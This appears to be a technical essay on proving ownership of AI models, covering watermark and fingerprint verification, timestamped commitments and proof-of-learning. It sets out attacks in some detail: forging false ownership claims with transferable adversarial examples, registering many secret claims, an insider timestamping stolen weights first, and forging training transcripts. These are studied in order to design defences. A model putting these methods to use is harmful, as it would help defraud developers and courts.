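Showing a watermark to a judge can expose the secret needed to remove it, and Adi and colleagues left a practical zero-knowledge solution as an open problem. *Provable Watermark Extraction*, by Bagad, Domb and colleagues, presents zkDL++, a solution for a related case. It works with Stable Signature, Meta's method for marking the images that a model generates. A separate neural network, the extractor, reads the mark from an image. Meta has to keep the extractor private to prevent attacks, so it is hard to prove in an ownership dispute that an image carries the mark.

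With zkDL++, the owner publishes a commitment to the extractor along with the watermarking system. The owner can later prove that the committed extractor finds the mark in an image, without revealing the extractor. The extractor has only nine convolution layers, one averaging layer and one final layer, and the proof takes 5.4 minutes for an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

The commitment stops the owner from inventing an extractor to suit a disputed image, but a dishonest owner could still commit at the start to an extractor that finds the mark in every image. A judge should therefore also ask for proofs that the extractor finds no mark in unrelated images.

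zkDL++ proves something about an image, not about the model that made it. To prove that a committed model carries a trigger set, the laboratory could use a proof of inference for each trigger, but it would have to hide the trigger inputs as well as the weights. Bits hidden in the weights should be much cheaper to prove. Reading Uchida and colleagues' 256-bit mark takes only about 147,000 multiplications, fewer than a language model does for a single token. But in either case the laboratory can prove this only about its own model, and the judge wants to know whether the rival's model carries the mark.

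### What these proofs can do in a theft dispute

An accuser can use a proof of inference to show how its committed model behaves. Suppose the judge collects the rival's answers to 200 questions in September and wants to know how the accuser's March model would have answered. A proof tied to the March commitment prevents the accuser from training a new model to imitate the rival and presenting the new model's answers as the March model's.

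Based on FlashProve's figures for Maverick, 200 full-length proofs would take about 34 minutes on one chip and fill 3.8 gigabytes. The laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model uses all of its weights for every token, roughly four times as many as Maverick uses, so two or three hours is more realistic. Multiple-choice questions would suit FlashProve's default setting best, because the whole answer is one token. The judge would still have to decide whether the two sets of answers are suspiciously similar.

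These proofs are more useful when the suspect cooperates, because an innocent rival can clear its name while keeping its model secret. For example, the rival might have finished its own model and published a timestamped commitment a year before the laboratory started training. If it can prove that the disputed answers came from those weights, it can't have copied the weights from the laboratory. A commitment from January would be less convincing, because the laboratory may already have had checkpoints by then that somebody could have stolen.

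For this to work, the judge has to prevent three tricks:

- A guilty rival could own an innocent model as well as the stolen one, and switch to the innocent one when the test begins. The judge should collect answers through an ordinary customer account first and ask for proofs of those answers afterwards.
- The rival could add hidden instructions that tell its innocent model to repeat the stolen model's answer word for word. Solberg requires the person checking to have the complete input, including any such instructions, and to reject a proof about anything longer.
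- The rival could take advantage of a loose standard for matching answers. Two good models often agree on which words are likely to come next, so an innocent model might appear to account for much of what a stolen one wrote.

An honest rival could also fail the test. Song notes that the outputs of the ordinary model and its whole-number version diverge in long texts and when two tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof. A judge therefore shouldn't infer guilt from one failure.

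A rival that is willing to trust an examiner can use a method that takes less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact summary of the largest values in the model's last layer as it writes each answer. An examiner with the weights can check the summary up to 100 times faster than the model wrote the answer, and the method made no mistakes in tests on three models. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight megabytes per million tokens, so a company could keep these records for all its answers, timestamp them every day, and use them only if somebody accused it.

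None of this works on an unwilling suspect, because only someone who has the weights can produce the proof. A thief has no reason to commit to a stolen model or prove anything about it. A court could order the rival to cooperate, but it would be simpler to order the rival to give the weights to an examiner.

Even a perfect proof of inference doesn't show who trained the weights. An employee who stole the weights could compute a commitment in FlashProve's format and produce proofs just as valid as the laboratory's. Similarly, Song says a proof in his own system shows possession of a valid record of the computation, not which machine did the work.

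## Why an earlier date does not prove authorship

When a thief and the laboratory both hold the same file, the laboratory will point to its date. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The accuser's commitment is older than anything the suspect can show.
2. The suspect's model matches the committed model.
3. Therefore, the suspect copied the model from the accuser.

This argument from priority holds only if the accuser obtained their model honestly, the two models don't share an older source, and an independently developed model wouldn't match the accuser's.

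Copyright has a similar problem. According to Copyright Hub, a British website, leaving a copy of your work with a solicitor can help to show that you had it on a certain date, but doesn't prove that you created it or that it is original. Todd points out that timestamping title deeds doesn't stop an owner from selling the same plot of land twice, because both buyers can hold a correctly dated deed. But he thinks dates narrow down the possible frauds. A timestamp on a gallery's receipt doesn't prove that the sale happened, but anyone who faked the receipt must have done so before that date.

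### A thief who registers first

Suppose the laboratory's training run ends at six in the evening on 1 March. An employee copies the weights at seven, computes a commitment to them that includes the rival's name, and has it timestamped ten minutes later. The laboratory gets its own timestamp the next afternoon. In September, the rival can open a commitment to the same weights with an earlier date than the laboratory's. Anyone who treated the earlier date as proof of authorship would then wrongly conclude that the laboratory had stolen the model.

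Several proposals, including *DAWN* (2019), would favour whoever made the earliest commitment. *GrOVe* (2023), a method for graph neural networks (which process data about connections, such as social networks), requires owners to get a certified timestamp before they deploy a model. This protects them against customers, who see the model only after deployment, but an insider can copy the model and timestamp it before the owner does.

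The laboratory can make the gap between finishing the model and registering it much shorter by having the training program compute and send the commitment as its last step. A thief then has only minutes to register the finished file first.

Registering weights quickly gives a laboratory less protection if an insider leaks a checkpoint during training. If a rival gets the checkpoint in mid-February and trains it for another week, it will have weights that the laboratory never had. The rival can register them on 25 February and accuse the laboratory of copying when the laboratory's model appears. A test for relatedness would correctly show that the two models are related, and the rival would have the earlier date. To show that its work came first, the laboratory would need dated evidence from earlier in its training run.

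### Someone else's open model

Liu and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had timestamped any existing model. If an open model's developer hasn't registered it, anyone can download it and make the only formal commitment to it. This shouldn't fool a judge if the model is famous, because download pages and news reports show how old it is. It is easier to falsely claim a model that is obscure or was released very recently.

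People do present other developers' models as their own. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), a Stanford team announced on 29 May 2024 that it could train Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text, for only $500. Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from a group founded by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

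The argument was partly about dates. A user called pzc163 asked, in a public complaint on Hugging Face, how the team could have used the Chinese model's tokenizer before that model was released. The team replied that the tokenizer came from an earlier MiniCPM model, but the two tokenizer files were different.

Better evidence came from data that the Chinese group had never published. The group had trained its model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using scans it had labelled itself. On about 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V gave the same answer as the Chinese model 87% of the time, while no other pair of models shared any answers. The two models got 236 and 194 images wrong, and 182 of those were the same images. These figures imply that the models gave the same wrong answer about 120 times. Two members of the Stanford team apologised and withdrew the model, saying that a third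 had written the code.

If the Stanford team had timestamped those weights before the Chinese group did, the date would have supported Stanford's claim, even though the bamboo characters would still have supported the Chinese group's, which was the correct one. A fingerprint read from the finished weights wouldn't have helped to settle the dispute because, as *iSeal* (2025) points out, anyone with the weights can produce one and claim the model.

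### A common ancestor

Two companies might each train the same open model further on their own data. Their models would resemble each other far more than unrelated models do, and one company's commitment would have the earlier date, but neither company would have copied the other.

A judge can test for a common source by comparing both models with likely public ancestors. If both are closer to the same public model than to each other, a common source is the better explanation. If the suspect's model is closer to the accuser's than to any of the public models, copying becomes more likely.

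Marks can also reveal the order in which people made a family of models. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a case in which a publisher releases a marked model, one company fine-tunes it and adds its own mark, and a second company fine-tunes that version. Both the publisher and the first company can find their marks in the second company's model. The publisher can also find its mark in the first company's model, but the first company can't find its own in the publisher's. This shows that the publisher's model came first, even if the publisher never registered anything.

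*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a subtler false claim. Someone copies a model's "grandparent" and presents it as the parent, to get credit for the work someone else did in between. The grandparent is older than the model and related to it, so both premises of the argument from priority are true. The proposed defence measures how closely the models are related and assumes that a model-sharing platform keeps the original records where the claimant can't alter them.

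### A match that means nothing

In January 2026, the head of PsionicAI accused the Korean company Upstage of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an older Chinese model. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found a similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a network.

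Upstage replied that these parameters would be very similar in any two such models. The measure was cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers. Lists of positive numbers near 1 all point in roughly the same direction. For example, (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.8, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 98.5%, although nobody copied one from the other. Upstage also showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reports, and the accuser apologised the next day.

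That accuser made an honest mistake and could have avoided it by measuring some unrelated models first. A dishonest accuser can look for such meaningless matches on purpose and register them in advance.

### A general scheme for ownership claims

Liu and colleagues describe a general form of ownership claim and show that 16 published watermarking and fingerprinting methods fit it. The accuser prepares a trigger set of inputs x and expected answers y, and then makes a timestamped commitment to

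(accuser's name, accuser's model, x, y, any other information the method needs).

In a dispute, the judge calculates a score for each model:

score = (trigger inputs on which the model gives the expected answer) / (all trigger inputs)

The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

1. The accuser's model scores above a threshold T.
2. The suspect's model also scores above T.
3. The commitment opens to the accuser's name, model and trigger set.
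4. The accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

The judge has to choose T before seeing any claims. The judge can train several unrelated models and use the highest score among them, but another innocent model might score higher. The judge can instead make copies of a model and use the lowest score among those, which usually makes false claims harder but lets some thieves escape. Liu and colleagues favour a mixed threshold, the average over unrelated models and copies.

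The fourth check defeats marks forged afterwards. Forging a mark requires the model, so if the owner made a commitment before anybody else had the model, the forger's date must be later. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks (2021)* likewise calls for an authorised timestamp when an adversary has added a second watermark.

The employee who had the file on the evening of 1 March could have the earlier date, though Liu and colleagues call this impossible for a forger. They are right about customers and downloaders.

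### Accusing models that don't exist yet

Liu and colleagues' main result is that an accuser can pass all four checks against a model that nobody copied, even if the accuser registers the claim before the developer starts building the model.

The attack uses adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. An alteration that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. The accuser therefore proceeds as follows:

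1. Collect data similar to what future rivals will probably use, and train a model on it. Train several helper models too.
2. Take 100 ordinary pictures and change their pixels, little by little, in whatever direction makes all of these models more wrong.
3. Register the altered pictures, with the wrong answers they produce, as a trigger set.
4. Wait for somebody to release a model for the same task.

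For each altered picture x̂ with the correct label y, the second step increases

L(F_A(x̂), y) + (1/n) Σ_j L(F_j(x̂), y),

where F_A is the accuser's model, F_1 to F_n are the helpers, and L measures how wrong an answer is. The helpers matter because a picture that fools 11 different models is more likely to fool a twelfth. Liu and colleagues repeated the adjustment 100 times and allowed no pixel to change by more than 16, so the pictures remained easy to recognise. If a watermarking method prescribes a particular wrong answer, the accuser can push the pictures towards that answer instead, although such pictures transfer less well.

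They tested the attack on six methods:

- Adi and colleagues' trigger set;
- an entangled watermark, which ties the triggers to features the model needs for its real work;
- a blind watermark, whose triggers look almost like ordinary pictures;
- DAWN;
- a fingerprint made of adversarial examples that are meant to fool only copies;
- dataset inference, which checks whether a suspect's model behaves as if it had learned from the accuser's training data.

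In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, the two sides used different network designs and shared no training images. The researchers also attacked Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, without knowing its design or training data. Their own model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

| Method | False claim's score, CIFAR-10 | Mixed / copies-only threshold | False claim's score, Rekognition | Mixed / copies-only threshold |
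|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set | 94.3 | 29.0 / 48.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 / 59.0 |
| Entangled watermark | 69.3 | 32.9 / 64.0 | 68.0 | 2.9 / 2.0 |
| Blind watermark | 94.3 | 61.5 / 100 | 68.4 | 55.5 / 56.0 |
| DAWN | 69.3 | 38.5 / 76.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 / 45.0 |
| Adversarial fingerprint | 94.3 | 57.5 / 87.0 | 68.4 | 28.5 / 36.0 |
| Dataset inference | 100 | 81.4 / 72.8 | 99.9 | 14.1 / 8.2 |

The scores are percentages of matching answers, except for dataset inference, which uses a scaled measure of statistical effect. Every false claim passed the mixed threshold. With the copies-only threshold, only the blind watermark and DAWN resisted false claims on CIFAR-10, and no scheme did on Rekognition. In one case, Rekognition classified a face as female with 99.8% confidence and, after the alterations, as male with 99.9% confidence.

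Dataset inference can fail even without a cheat. With an honest trigger set, an unrelated CIFAR-10 model could already reach 90.

The attack takes little compute. Preparing the pictures took 9 to 19 minutes on one GPU, and training the ten helpers for CIFAR-10 would take about three hours. The accuser also doesn't need a highly accurate model. One that was 75% accurate was enough to pass the mixed thresholds against a suspect's model that was 86.3% accurate.

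All of these tests used image classifiers, and the accuser always had data similar to the suspect's. Liu and colleagues accept that the attack might fail against a valuable model trained on rare or private data. They didn't test language models, but many of those learn from much the same public text, so it would be unwise to assume that they are safe from the attack.

The attack works because a timestamp proves that a trigger set is old, but not that it identifies only one model. A commitment to the weights doesn't have this weakness when the judge has the suspect's weight file, because nobody can predict the weights of a model that a rival trains independently.

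### Remedies and their costs

The judge could ask for a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules when making the trigger set. This doesn't work for watermarks, because the accuser can choose bad pictures before the steps the proof covers. For fingerprints, which come from the model, the proof would also have to cover the model's training. Liu and colleagues think that would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

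More practically, the judge can train several unrelated models and run the trigger set on them. If the claim succeeds against these too, it's worthless. Training a model takes minutes for CIFAR-10, but could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large language model. The judge could use other developers' public models instead, but a dishonest accuser can study those in advance and choose triggers that fail on them. Even when the judge's models are private, an accuser who files many claims can learn how they behave, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

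Having someone other than the accuser choose the test is better still. In *GENIE* (2024), a watermarking method for graph neural networks, the judge supplies the trigger set when the owner registers and posts the set's hash on a dated public board. An owner with no matching record loses the dispute. Every owner therefore has to register every model with the judge, although few owners will ever have a dispute.

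Fingerprints are more convenient, because the judge can create the test after a dispute begins. The owner's original commitment needs to cover only a name and the weights, as C does. GrOVe works this way too, with the verifier choosing the fingerprint. The judge should still try the test on unrelated models, because a cheat might have trained the registered model to produce misleading fingerprints.

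Suspects can also protect themselves from false claims by training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still pass the mixed threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' method. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It seems wrong to expect innocent developers to accept these drawbacks for so little protection.

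### Choosing the answer in advance

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, found a similar weakness in fingerprints that compare how two models respond to the same inputs. In their attack, the cheat registers very easy pictures instead of difficult ones. Every competent model classifies the easy pictures correctly and with great confidence, so unrelated models look alike. With one method, ModelDiff, the average distance between unrelated dog-breed classifiers fell from 0.131 to 0.093, which made them look more alike than real copies, whose average distance was 0.108.

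Their solution is to fix the answer in advance. The developer registers a pattern of 256 bits, such as a 16-by-16 picture of a file and a pen, and then finds inputs that make the model spell it out. The model itself doesn't change. In one version, each bit comes from an ordinary picture and a slightly altered copy:

bit = 1 if the cosine similarity of the model's two outputs is at least 0.924, and −1 otherwise.

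The developer adjusts the altered pictures until the bits spell the pattern, both on the original model and on copies that the developer has fine-tuned or otherwise modified. The judge later reads the bits from the suspect's model and accepts the claim if no more than 31.6% are wrong. If an unrelated model's bits were like coin tosses, it would pass with a probability of at most

Σ_{d=0}^{80} C(256, d) / 2^256 ≤ 10^−9.

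FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies in the tests, including distilled ones, and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated models. Earlier methods that use only queries raised false alarms in 4% to 39.6% of those comparisons. When Shao and colleagues attacked their own method by also optimising the pictures on unrelated models, the error rates of other unrelated models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

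The probability of 10^−9 applies to accidental matches, not to a cheat who optimises the pictures, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof against false claims. If the accuser may register any pattern, a cheat could also choose pictures first, see which bits most models produce, and register those bits as the target. Shao and colleagues found that a pattern of random noise worked as well as a drawing, so a judge couldn't reject a claim just because its pattern looked meaningless. A registry could stop a cheat from choosing the pattern this way by deriving it from the developer's name.

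Russinovich and colleagues take a similar approach with language models. The owner writes ten unusual questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". To pick the reply to each question, the owner hashes that question together with all ten questions and the whole list, then uses the last byte of the digest to choose from the list. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give those replies. The judge accepts a claim if the suspect's model gives at least two of the ten. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of a false match at 4.48 in 100,000, assuming that an unrelated model gives any particular reply one time in a thousand.

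That figure applies to an accuser who tries only once. A dishonest accuser could look for questions that most models already answer with something on the list, and then reorder the list, which changes every digest. Each new order would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of giving at least two matches, so a computer would almost immediately find one that does. The judge can prevent this by requiring eight matches instead of two. A false claim would then need around 4 × 10^17 attempts, while a model that gives each reply 90% of the time would still pass 93% of the time.

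### Three hundred secret claims

An accuser who can't test claims in advance can still register a large number of them and open only the one that happens to match. If each claim has a probability p of matching an innocent model, and the claims are independent, then the chance that at least one of N claims matches is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 300 claims has an independent 1% chance of matching by coincidence, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. On average, three would match. The judge would see a single commitment with an early date and a match that seems to have had only a 1% chance of happening by coincidence.

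| Chance of a false match per claim | Chance of at least one in 300 claims |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 4.48 in 100,000 (Russinovich and colleagues) | 1.3% |
| 1 in a billion (FIT-Print) | 0.00003% |

The dating methods do not prevent this, and with OpenTimestamps 300 secret commitments cost no more than one. Todd defended this trade-off on a Bitcoin mailing list, writing that timestamps are limited in what they can prove but almost free, and that proving uniqueness takes much more engineering.

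A public registry could solve the problem by numbering each claimant's claims. It would check the claimant's identity, give each new claim the next number under that name, and publish the number, date and commitment but not the contents. The judge would consider only registered claims, and would know how many other claims the accuser had registered.

The judge can then correct for them by multiplying p by N, because the chance of at least one false match is never more than Np, even when the claims aren't independent. If an accuser has 300 claims and a match with a 1% false-match probability, the corrected value is 300 × 0.01 = 3, so the match is no evidence at all. To keep the total risk to at most 1%, each claim would need a false-match probability of at most 1 in 30,000. If the accuser also tried all 300 claims on 20 companies' models, there would be 6,000 comparisons, and each would need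 a probability of at most 1 in 600,000.

This correction makes little difference to an honest accuser. If the probability of a chance match is one in a billion, multiplying it by 300 still leaves it below one in three million. Exact matches between weights need no correction, so a laboratory can register hundreds of checkpoints without weakening its case.

A cheat could spread the claims over 300 shell companies, though identity checks and a small fee would make this harder. A stricter judge could multiply the probability by the number of claims in the whole registry, whoever made them. With a million claims, a probability of one in a billion becomes one in a thousand, which might not be enough. Developers could compensate by using longer patterns.

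### Who would run a registry

FIT-Print needs a trustworthy institution to register each model, its test inputs and its target pattern, and Shao and colleagues admit that no such institution exists yet. They suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could do this. According to the GrOVe paper, owners can be expected to register their models for protection against theft, and perhaps because regulators or insurers will require it.

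If a registry published only commitments, it couldn't detect the employee's theft on 1 March, because the rival's commitment and the laboratory's would look like unrelated random values until somebody opened them. A registry that held the models, as FIT-Print's would, could compare each new model with the older ones. It would detect on 2 March that two parties had registered the same file, and the laboratory could investigate while its access logs were recent and the employee still worked there. But every developer would have to entrust its weights to one institution, which would be a very attractive target for thieves.

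## Committing to the training run as well as the final weights

The employee who copied the model on the evening of 1 March got an earlier date than the laboratory because the laboratory dated nothing until training was over. Suppose instead that on each day of a 100-day run starting on 21 November, the training program had saved a checkpoint, computed a commitment to it and sent the commitment for timestamping. The employee's earliest record would still be from 1 March, but the laboratory could open one from 22 November. A thief who has only the finished weights cannot get dates for the earlier stages.

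Dated checkpoints would also help against the rival who continued training from a checkpoint leaked in mid-February, because the laboratory would have more than 80 checkpoints dated before the leak.

### What a hundred checkpoints cost

The laboratory keeps the 100 checkpoints private, which takes 14 terabytes of storage at 140 gigabytes each. It publishes only the 32-byte commitments, which total 3,200 bytes. At one gigabyte a second, hashing all the checkpoints takes about four hours, spread over the 100 days.

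A judge who wants to rerun part of the training needs the weights and also two running averages for each weight, which the usual training procedure for large language models uses to set how far that weight moves next. At four bytes each, these averages add 56 terabytes. Storing the total of 70 terabytes costs very little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Xie and Yu's updatable commitment would probably save little here, because a training step normally changes nearly all of the weights.

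The judge has to check that training from each checkpoint produces the next, because dates alone don't show that the checkpoints come from the same training run. A thief could timestamp a new file of random numbers every day for months, then timestamp the stolen weights as the final checkpoint.

### Proof-of-learning

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early way to check this. The developer builds a hash tree over the training data and checkpoints. The verifier later chooses which stretches of training to examine, and the developer reveals only the data for those stretches.

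A year later, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a similar idea into a method for settling who trained a model. It relies on the fact that training is a long series of small, repeatable steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's mistakes on them:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (gradient of the loss on batch i)

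The gradient measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Anyone who has W_{i−1}, the batch and the settings can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives W_i.

The developer stores a checkpoint every k steps, a list of which examples went into each batch, digests of the training data, and the settings. The verifier then does the following:

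1. Load one of the checkpoints, W_t.
2. Train it for k steps on the recorded batches with the recorded settings.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the next recorded checkpoint, W_{t+k}.
4. Accept the segment if the distance is below a threshold, δ.

The record must begin either with randomly drawn weights or with a model that has a valid record of its own. Otherwise a thief could name the stolen weights as the starting point and train for one more day.

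Rerunning every segment would cost as much as the original training. If a run cost $100 million and had 100 segments, the judge would pay about $1 million to rerun each one. Suppose the judge can afford to rerun 20, chosen at random. If ten of the 100 segments are false, the judge will miss them all about 10% of the time. If only one is false, the chance of missing it is 80%. A thief may need only one false segment, because they could train a poor model honestly for 99 segments and then jump to the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues therefore suggested rerunning the segments in which the weights changed most, since a jump like this would be an unusually large change.

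Jia and colleagues assumed that the thief had the finished weights and all the training data, but not the random choices made during training. The obvious way to forge a training record is to work backwards from the finished weights. They found that reversing gradient descent takes at least as much work as training, and concluded that forging a record would not be worth the trouble.

### Why an honest rerun gives a different answer

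The threshold δ can't normally be zero, because computers round their results. If a chip using bfloat16 adds 0.003 to 1, it rounds the result down to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding 1 to that gives about 1.0078. AI chips add up millions of numbers at once, often in an order that favors speed, so two honest runs of the same step can give slightly different weights.

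Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences on four small networks by rerunning each recorded step ten times. With four-byte numbers, the largest distance was about 10^−8 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits and no more than 10^−6 for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Training partly in bfloat16 raised it to as much as 6 × 10^−4 for an image classifier.

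Turning off the software's search for the fastest method eliminated the differences, but only if the rerun used the same model of chip. Between two different chips, the distance for the digit network was still about 10^−6. A judge who measures errors of 10^−8 on their own chip and sets δ accordingly would therefore reject an honest developer who had trained on the other chip.

A laboratory that expects a dispute can make its training exactly repeatable from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the resulting slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight high-end chips. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips are harder to make repeatable.

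The judge first hashes the recorded checkpoint and requires an exact match with the dated commitment, then uses the tolerance δ only to compare that checkpoint with the rerun. In *PoLO*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier scheme that also compared hashes of the rerun's result, and point out that an honest developer could easily fail such a test.

### How false transcripts passed

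By 2022, researchers had shown that a thief could forge a training record with less compute than training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, explained why in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

The test has two weaknesses. It tolerates rounding errors, so two checkpoints that are close enough together can pass even though no real training connects them. The verifier also reruns only part of the record, so a cheat who knows how the verifier chooses segments can make sure that the chosen ones are genuine.

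The first published attack was less serious than it looked, because it worked only if the attacker could choose settings that the verifier should control. In one test, the checkpoints were 100 steps apart and the verifier accepted a difference of 10%. When Fang and colleagues made both settings ten times stricter, the attack failed. Their own forgeries, however, worked under many different settings and took a fraction of the computation.

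They also concluded that nobody can yet prove this kind of check secure. A proof would have to show that knowing the finished weights doesn't let a thief produce a valid record with less work, and that depends on unsolved questions about how training works. But they found no practical attack that exploits this gap. The successful forgeries exploited the tolerance and the partial checking, both of which a judge can tighten with some extra work.

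A developer who did train the model can also falsify the transcript to lie about the data, by keeping the real checkpoints and swapping some batches for others that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. Earlier papers had warned that this could make it impossible to establish what any model was trained on. Suliman and colleagues compared the errors these swaps cause with ordinary rounding errors. When a whole batch was replaced, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than rounding errors in most number formats, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16. A swap was hard to detect only when it replaced a single example in a large batch, and even then only at some stages of training.

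Suliman and colleagues therefore think a well-informed verifier can catch the existing attacks of this type. This is encouraging, but their largest network had fewer than six million weights, and their result doesn't cover Fang and colleagues' attacks, in which the cheat also invents the checkpoints.

Dated commitments should make those attacks much harder. A thief who works backwards from the finished weights has to invent the earlier checkpoints after the theft, and can't give them earlier dates. If the judge accepts only checkpoints that the claimant timestamped as they were produced, any false part of the record must be dated after the theft. The judge could then rerun every segment from around that date instead of picking segments from the whole run. Fang and colleagues didn't test this defence, but they called commitments a promising direction and said that committing to the dataset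 would need particular care.

### Fixing the start and the data in advance

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers how governments could check that AI developers follow rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a hashed snapshot of the weights in their memory. An inspector could later ask the developer for a training transcript that explains the snapshot.

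A proof of training transcript has to establish that retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshot, and that no other valid transcript would have done so. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than training, but a government might face a developer, or another government, willing to use more compute than the original run to hide what it did.

Shavit recommends two precautions. First, the developer generates the starting weights from a seed, a short value that a public program expands into billions of random-looking numbers. The inspector can then generate the same weights again, which prevents a dishonest developer from choosing starting weights that are already close to a stolen model's. Second, the developer commits to the data and settings before training begins, so that they can't design training examples to push the weights towards those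 of the stolen model.

In the invented case, the laboratory would publish a commitment to its dataset, code and settings on 20 November, the day before training starts. If it also mixed a public random value from that day into the seed, it could show that training did not begin before that date.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combine the two precautions by computing the seed from the data:

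s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand)

Here d_1 to d_a are the training examples, H is a hash function, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which lets them try different seeds on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the examples. Changing one letter of one example gives a completely different order. Someone who wants to cheat by adding a specially designed example can't predict when the model will see it or what the weights will be by then, so they can't work out in which direction it will move the weights.

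### Testing whether the model saw the data

Rerunning segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to apply to every segment. They found that a language model briefly remembers what it has just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 throughout. If the loss on a certain passage is 3.19 before the segment that contains it and 3.05 afterwards, M rises from 0.01 to 0.15. It then falls gradually as the model reads other things. In an honest transcript, M should be highest at the checkpoint immediately after each passage.

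They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints, and made false transcripts of four kinds:

| False transcript | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | A sudden large change in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No sign that the model had just read the claimed data |
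| Extra data left out of the record | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun fails to reproduce |
| Data in the record that the model never saw | Too many examples that the model doesn't remember |

The last test gives an upper limit on how much data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose during the segment for a sample of held-out passages, and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. Passages that the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, but about 10% of any skipped passages will, as with held-out text. If only 2% of the claimed passages fall below it, the developer skipped at most 0.02 / 0.10 = 20% of them. In the experiments, the test reliably distinguished honest segments from those with as little as 5% of the data skipped.

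When they use 1% of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any reruns. Choi and colleagues tried models of up to a billion weights and found that the memory effect was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

The tests miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so they can't rule out a few copyrighted books or a deliberately planted backdoor. The seed also has to come from data that exist before training, but in reinforcement learning, a common later stage, the model learns from its own attempts, so nobody can commit to that data in advance. The verifier sees the weights, data and code, which the laboratory might allow only inside a secure facility.

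Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved their method secure, and they expect new attacks. For an ownership dispute, their seed is probably more useful than their memory tests, because it takes almost no extra work and a thief can't add it to a model afterwards. The order of the data can also leave traces in the finished weights, which matters for altered copies.

### Choosing between rival transcripts

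A judge may have two transcripts for the same model but no permission to look at either side's private data. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this situation in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. They divide the forgeries that earlier schemes miss into two groups. In the first, the forger uses a training program that secretly steers towards the stolen weights. In the second, the forger fabricates training data or has no data that would produce the record.

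Their idea is that honest training leaves information about the data in the checkpoints. A steered program takes some of its information from the stolen model instead, so its checkpoints depend less on the data. If D is the data and T is the series of checkpoints, and D′ and T′ are the cheat's versions, they prove that under their assumptions

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate I directly for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights or more, so the judge uses a substitute:

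1. Check that each record is complete and that its starting weights look properly random.
2. For each record, construct artificial examples that would move the weights along the recorded path.
3. Train new models on those examples and test them on real data.
4. Favour the record whose examples produce the most accurate models.

Chang and colleagues tried this with three image classifiers and two sets of pictures, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each time, an honest record competed against seven forged ones. The figures below divide the honest record's accuracy by that of the best forgery, so anything above 1 is a success:

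| Pictures | Small network | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 artificial examples | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 artificial examples | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

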